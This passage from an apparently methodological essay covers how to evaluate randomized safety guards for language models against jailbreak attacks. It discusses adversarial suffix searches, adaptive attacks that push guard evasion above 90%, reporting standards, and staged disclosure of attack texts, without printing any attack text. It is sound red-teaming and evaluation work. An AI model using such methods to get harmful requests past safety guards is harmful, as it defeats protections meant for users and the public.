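The reported result describes what the tested attacks achieved, and a better attack might achieve more. The uncertainty interval accounts for random variation in the choice of requests and in the guard's draws, but not for the possibility that the search missed stronger suffixes. The result applies only to requests of the kind tested.

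The results also don't show whether fewer than 5% of harmful requests would produce harmful answers within ten tries, the example claim given earlier. They measure how many texts pass the guard, and a chatbot might refuse more than half of those. Testing the claim requires running the guard and the chatbot together.

### Standards inherited from image classifiers

Most of these reporting rules come from research on images. In their 2019 checklist, Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state what the attacker knows about the randomness, describe every attack with its settings, and report accuracy without an attack. If a defence can reject inputs, researchers should also show how the rejection threshold affects that accuracy. Carlini and colleagues prefer a short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long one of near-duplicates.

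It also recommends reporting the result of the strongest attack on each input, instead of each attack's average over all inputs. Suppose a token search gets 40 of 400 requests past the guard and a rewriting attack gets 60 past, with 20 in common. Together they get 80 requests past, or 20%, although the better attack alone reaches only 15%. If the guard is randomized, the evaluator needs fresh random draws to measure the success of the attack chosen for each request.

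Tramèr and colleagues explain why failed attacks belong in a report. The share of new defences that their designers tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, yet better attacks broke all thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues studied. They suspect this was partly because earlier papers usually showed only the final, successful attack. Designers then reused that attack on new defences without knowing how its inventors had found it or what they had tried before. Tramèr and colleagues therefore recorded their first guesses about each defence and the experiments that followed. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, so running a standard package isn't enough.

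*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) describes a procedure for testing randomized defences with AutoAttack, the best-known package. The gradient attacks average 20 gradients at each step, and the black-box attack keeps a change only if it lowers the average loss over 20 runs. The procedure omits the package's fourth attack, which stops so close to the decision boundary that a little noise can make it fail. It then tests each attacked image five times, keeps the attack that fooled the classifier most often on that image, and reports the mean and standard deviation over five runs. The measured accuracy was lower than the published figure for all nine randomized models in the paper, and more than ten points lower for seven of them. The paper concluded that AutoAttack was suitable for randomized defences.

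Later tests don't support that conclusion. Sitawarin and colleagues found that AutoAttack's "random" mode, which uses two gradient attacks with 20 draws per step, was weaker against random image transformations than its standard mode, and that both were weaker than plain gradient averaging. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found a similar problem with another randomized image defence. AutoAttack left it 61.8% accurate on CIFAR-10. An attack with 100 draws per step, 1,000 steps and starting points taken from attacks on other models reduced accuracy to 13.8%. A report that listed only the AutoAttack result would have overstated the defence's accuracy by 48 points, far more than the width of any error bar on that result.

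Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) excluded all randomized models from *RobustBench*, their public ranking of image classifiers. They did so partly because a randomized model can classify the same image differently on each run, so accuracy under attack needs a different definition. Noise in the gradient estimates also makes standard attacks much less effective, and averaging doesn't always fix this. They chose to leave out some good defences rather than greatly overstate the robustness of bad ones. They accept that randomness can improve robustness and make certificates possible, and they promise to include randomized models if a reliable standard test appears.

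Two of RobustBench's other rules would suit a ranking of text guards. Its maintainers run the standard attack themselves instead of relying on the designers' figures. RobustBench also has a column for the lowest accuracy to which any attack has reduced each model, so a model's entry changes when a stronger attack appears. Carlini and colleagues ask for the same correction in papers. If a defence claimed 99% accuracy and someone later reduced it to 80%, they say new work should compare itself with 80%.

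### Recommendations for language models

Some recent advice on language models focuses on measuring attacks carefully, and some on making them stronger. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis et al.) focuses on measurement. Its minimum list of details to report includes how many consecutive harmful verdicts the attack needed before accepting a prompt, how many the final test required, the judge's temperature and confidence intervals. It treats the attack's random seed and the target model's temperature as less important, because it considers comparisons between attacks valid without them.

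That exemption doesn't suit randomized guards. Changing the target's temperature moved success rates by up to 18 points in their own tests, and when a guard samples its verdict, temperature partly determines the randomness being tested. Reporting a temperature of zero isn't enough either, because outputs can still vary. Monteuuis and colleagues sent each of 20 harmless prompts ten times to two commercial models at temperature zero. Answers matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Evaluators who use a hosted judge should save its verdicts, because rerunning the judge may give different ones.

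*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr and colleagues, focuses on the strength of the attacks used in an evaluation. Most of the twelve defences they tested had reported attack success rates near zero, but their own attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. They recommend large computing budgets, several kinds of attack and human testers who have full details of the defence. They also checked successful attacks by hand to make sure that none merely exploited the scoring. They think an evaluation can never prove that a defence is robust, only show that strong attempts to break it failed. They warn against ranking the twelve defences by their results, because the benchmarks differed.

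An evaluator could complete Monteuuis and colleagues' list for a weak attack and publish a precise success rate that is irrelevant to the defence's robustness. Someone who followed only Nasr and colleagues' advice could build a strong attack but report a success rate that nobody else can reproduce. Evaluators who are short of time should put a strong attack before careful measurement, because careful measurement usually corrects the success rate by a few points or a few tens of points, whereas a stronger attack can raise it from near zero to above 90%.

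Monteuuis and colleagues also count a prompt only if every repeated verdict is "harmful". The specimen report instead counts a single miss within a stated budget, because its attacker needs only one miss.

Beyer and colleagues add that comparisons should either give both attacks the same budget or compare the budgets they need to reach the same success rate. They want reports to separate attacks that test one finished prompt from attacks that keep trying until something works. They also recommend using more than one judge. When they ran two popular judges on more than five million answers, the measured success rates differed by up to 25% on particular attacks.

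An attack success rate can mislead if it is reported without the attacker's budget. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built 21 scenarios for testing AI agents against attackers who adjust to earlier replies. Counting only the attacker's first turn gave success rates of 0% to 1%, which would make the agents look very robust if the report left out the one-turn limit. Which of two attacks succeeds more often can also change with the budget, as Feng and colleagues found on GPT-4.1-mini, so a curve of success rate against budget is safer than a single number.

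### Releasing code and attack texts

Other evaluators can check a guard much faster if they have its code. Carlini and colleagues note that the team that examined image defences in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them. Carlini and colleagues also ask for the exact trained model that the researchers tested, with a single command that runs the whole defence on one input. Nasr and colleagues want defences to be easy to query, so that human testers can attack them too.

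Publishing raw results also helps, because papers contain mistakes. Feng and colleagues give the average error of their prediction method as 1.66 points in the abstract and 1.25 in the introduction. Readers could resolve the discrepancy from a file with one line per verdict. For a randomized guard, each line should identify the request and the attack text, and give the seed, the number of copies flagged, the verdict and the judge's decision. Publishing the test seeds doesn't help an attacker as long as the deployed guard makes fresh draws that nobody can predict from them.

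Attack texts are riskier to publish than attack code, because anyone can paste a finished text, while using the code takes skill and computing power. New random draws don't fix the weakness, because people can resubmit the text. The developer can block the exact text, but small variations may still work.

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their attack methods, but argue that keeping them secret would be more dangerous because developers would keep deploying defences that only appear to work. They published the methods and several example texts, some of them cut short. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen defences before submitting their paper and offered them code or examples to check. All but one group replied, and the rest accepted that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues then released all their code. Those defences were research projects,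 however, and the developers of a guard that protects a public service may need more time to repair it.

An evaluator of a deployed guard could release the material in stages:

1. Send the developer the full report, the code and the attack texts, and agree on a publication date.
2. On that date, publish the settings, the results for each request and a cryptographic hash of the file of attack texts. The hash reveals nothing useful about the texts but lets others confirm later that nobody has changed them.
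3. Give the texts to independent evaluators who agree to keep them private, so that they can check whether the texts are still harmful and how often the guard misses them.
4. Release the attack code once the developer has repaired the guard, or after a fixed period if the developer does nothing.

Without the fixed period, a developer could delay publication forever. Until the code is public, outsiders have to trust the independent evaluators' account of the attack. To reduce that dependence, the evaluators can also publish a copy of the guard retrained to flag a harmless subject, such as cookery, together with suffixes that get cookery questions past it. Anyone could then check the masking, the vote and the retry curve without handling dangerous text, although the miss rates would differ from those of the real guard.
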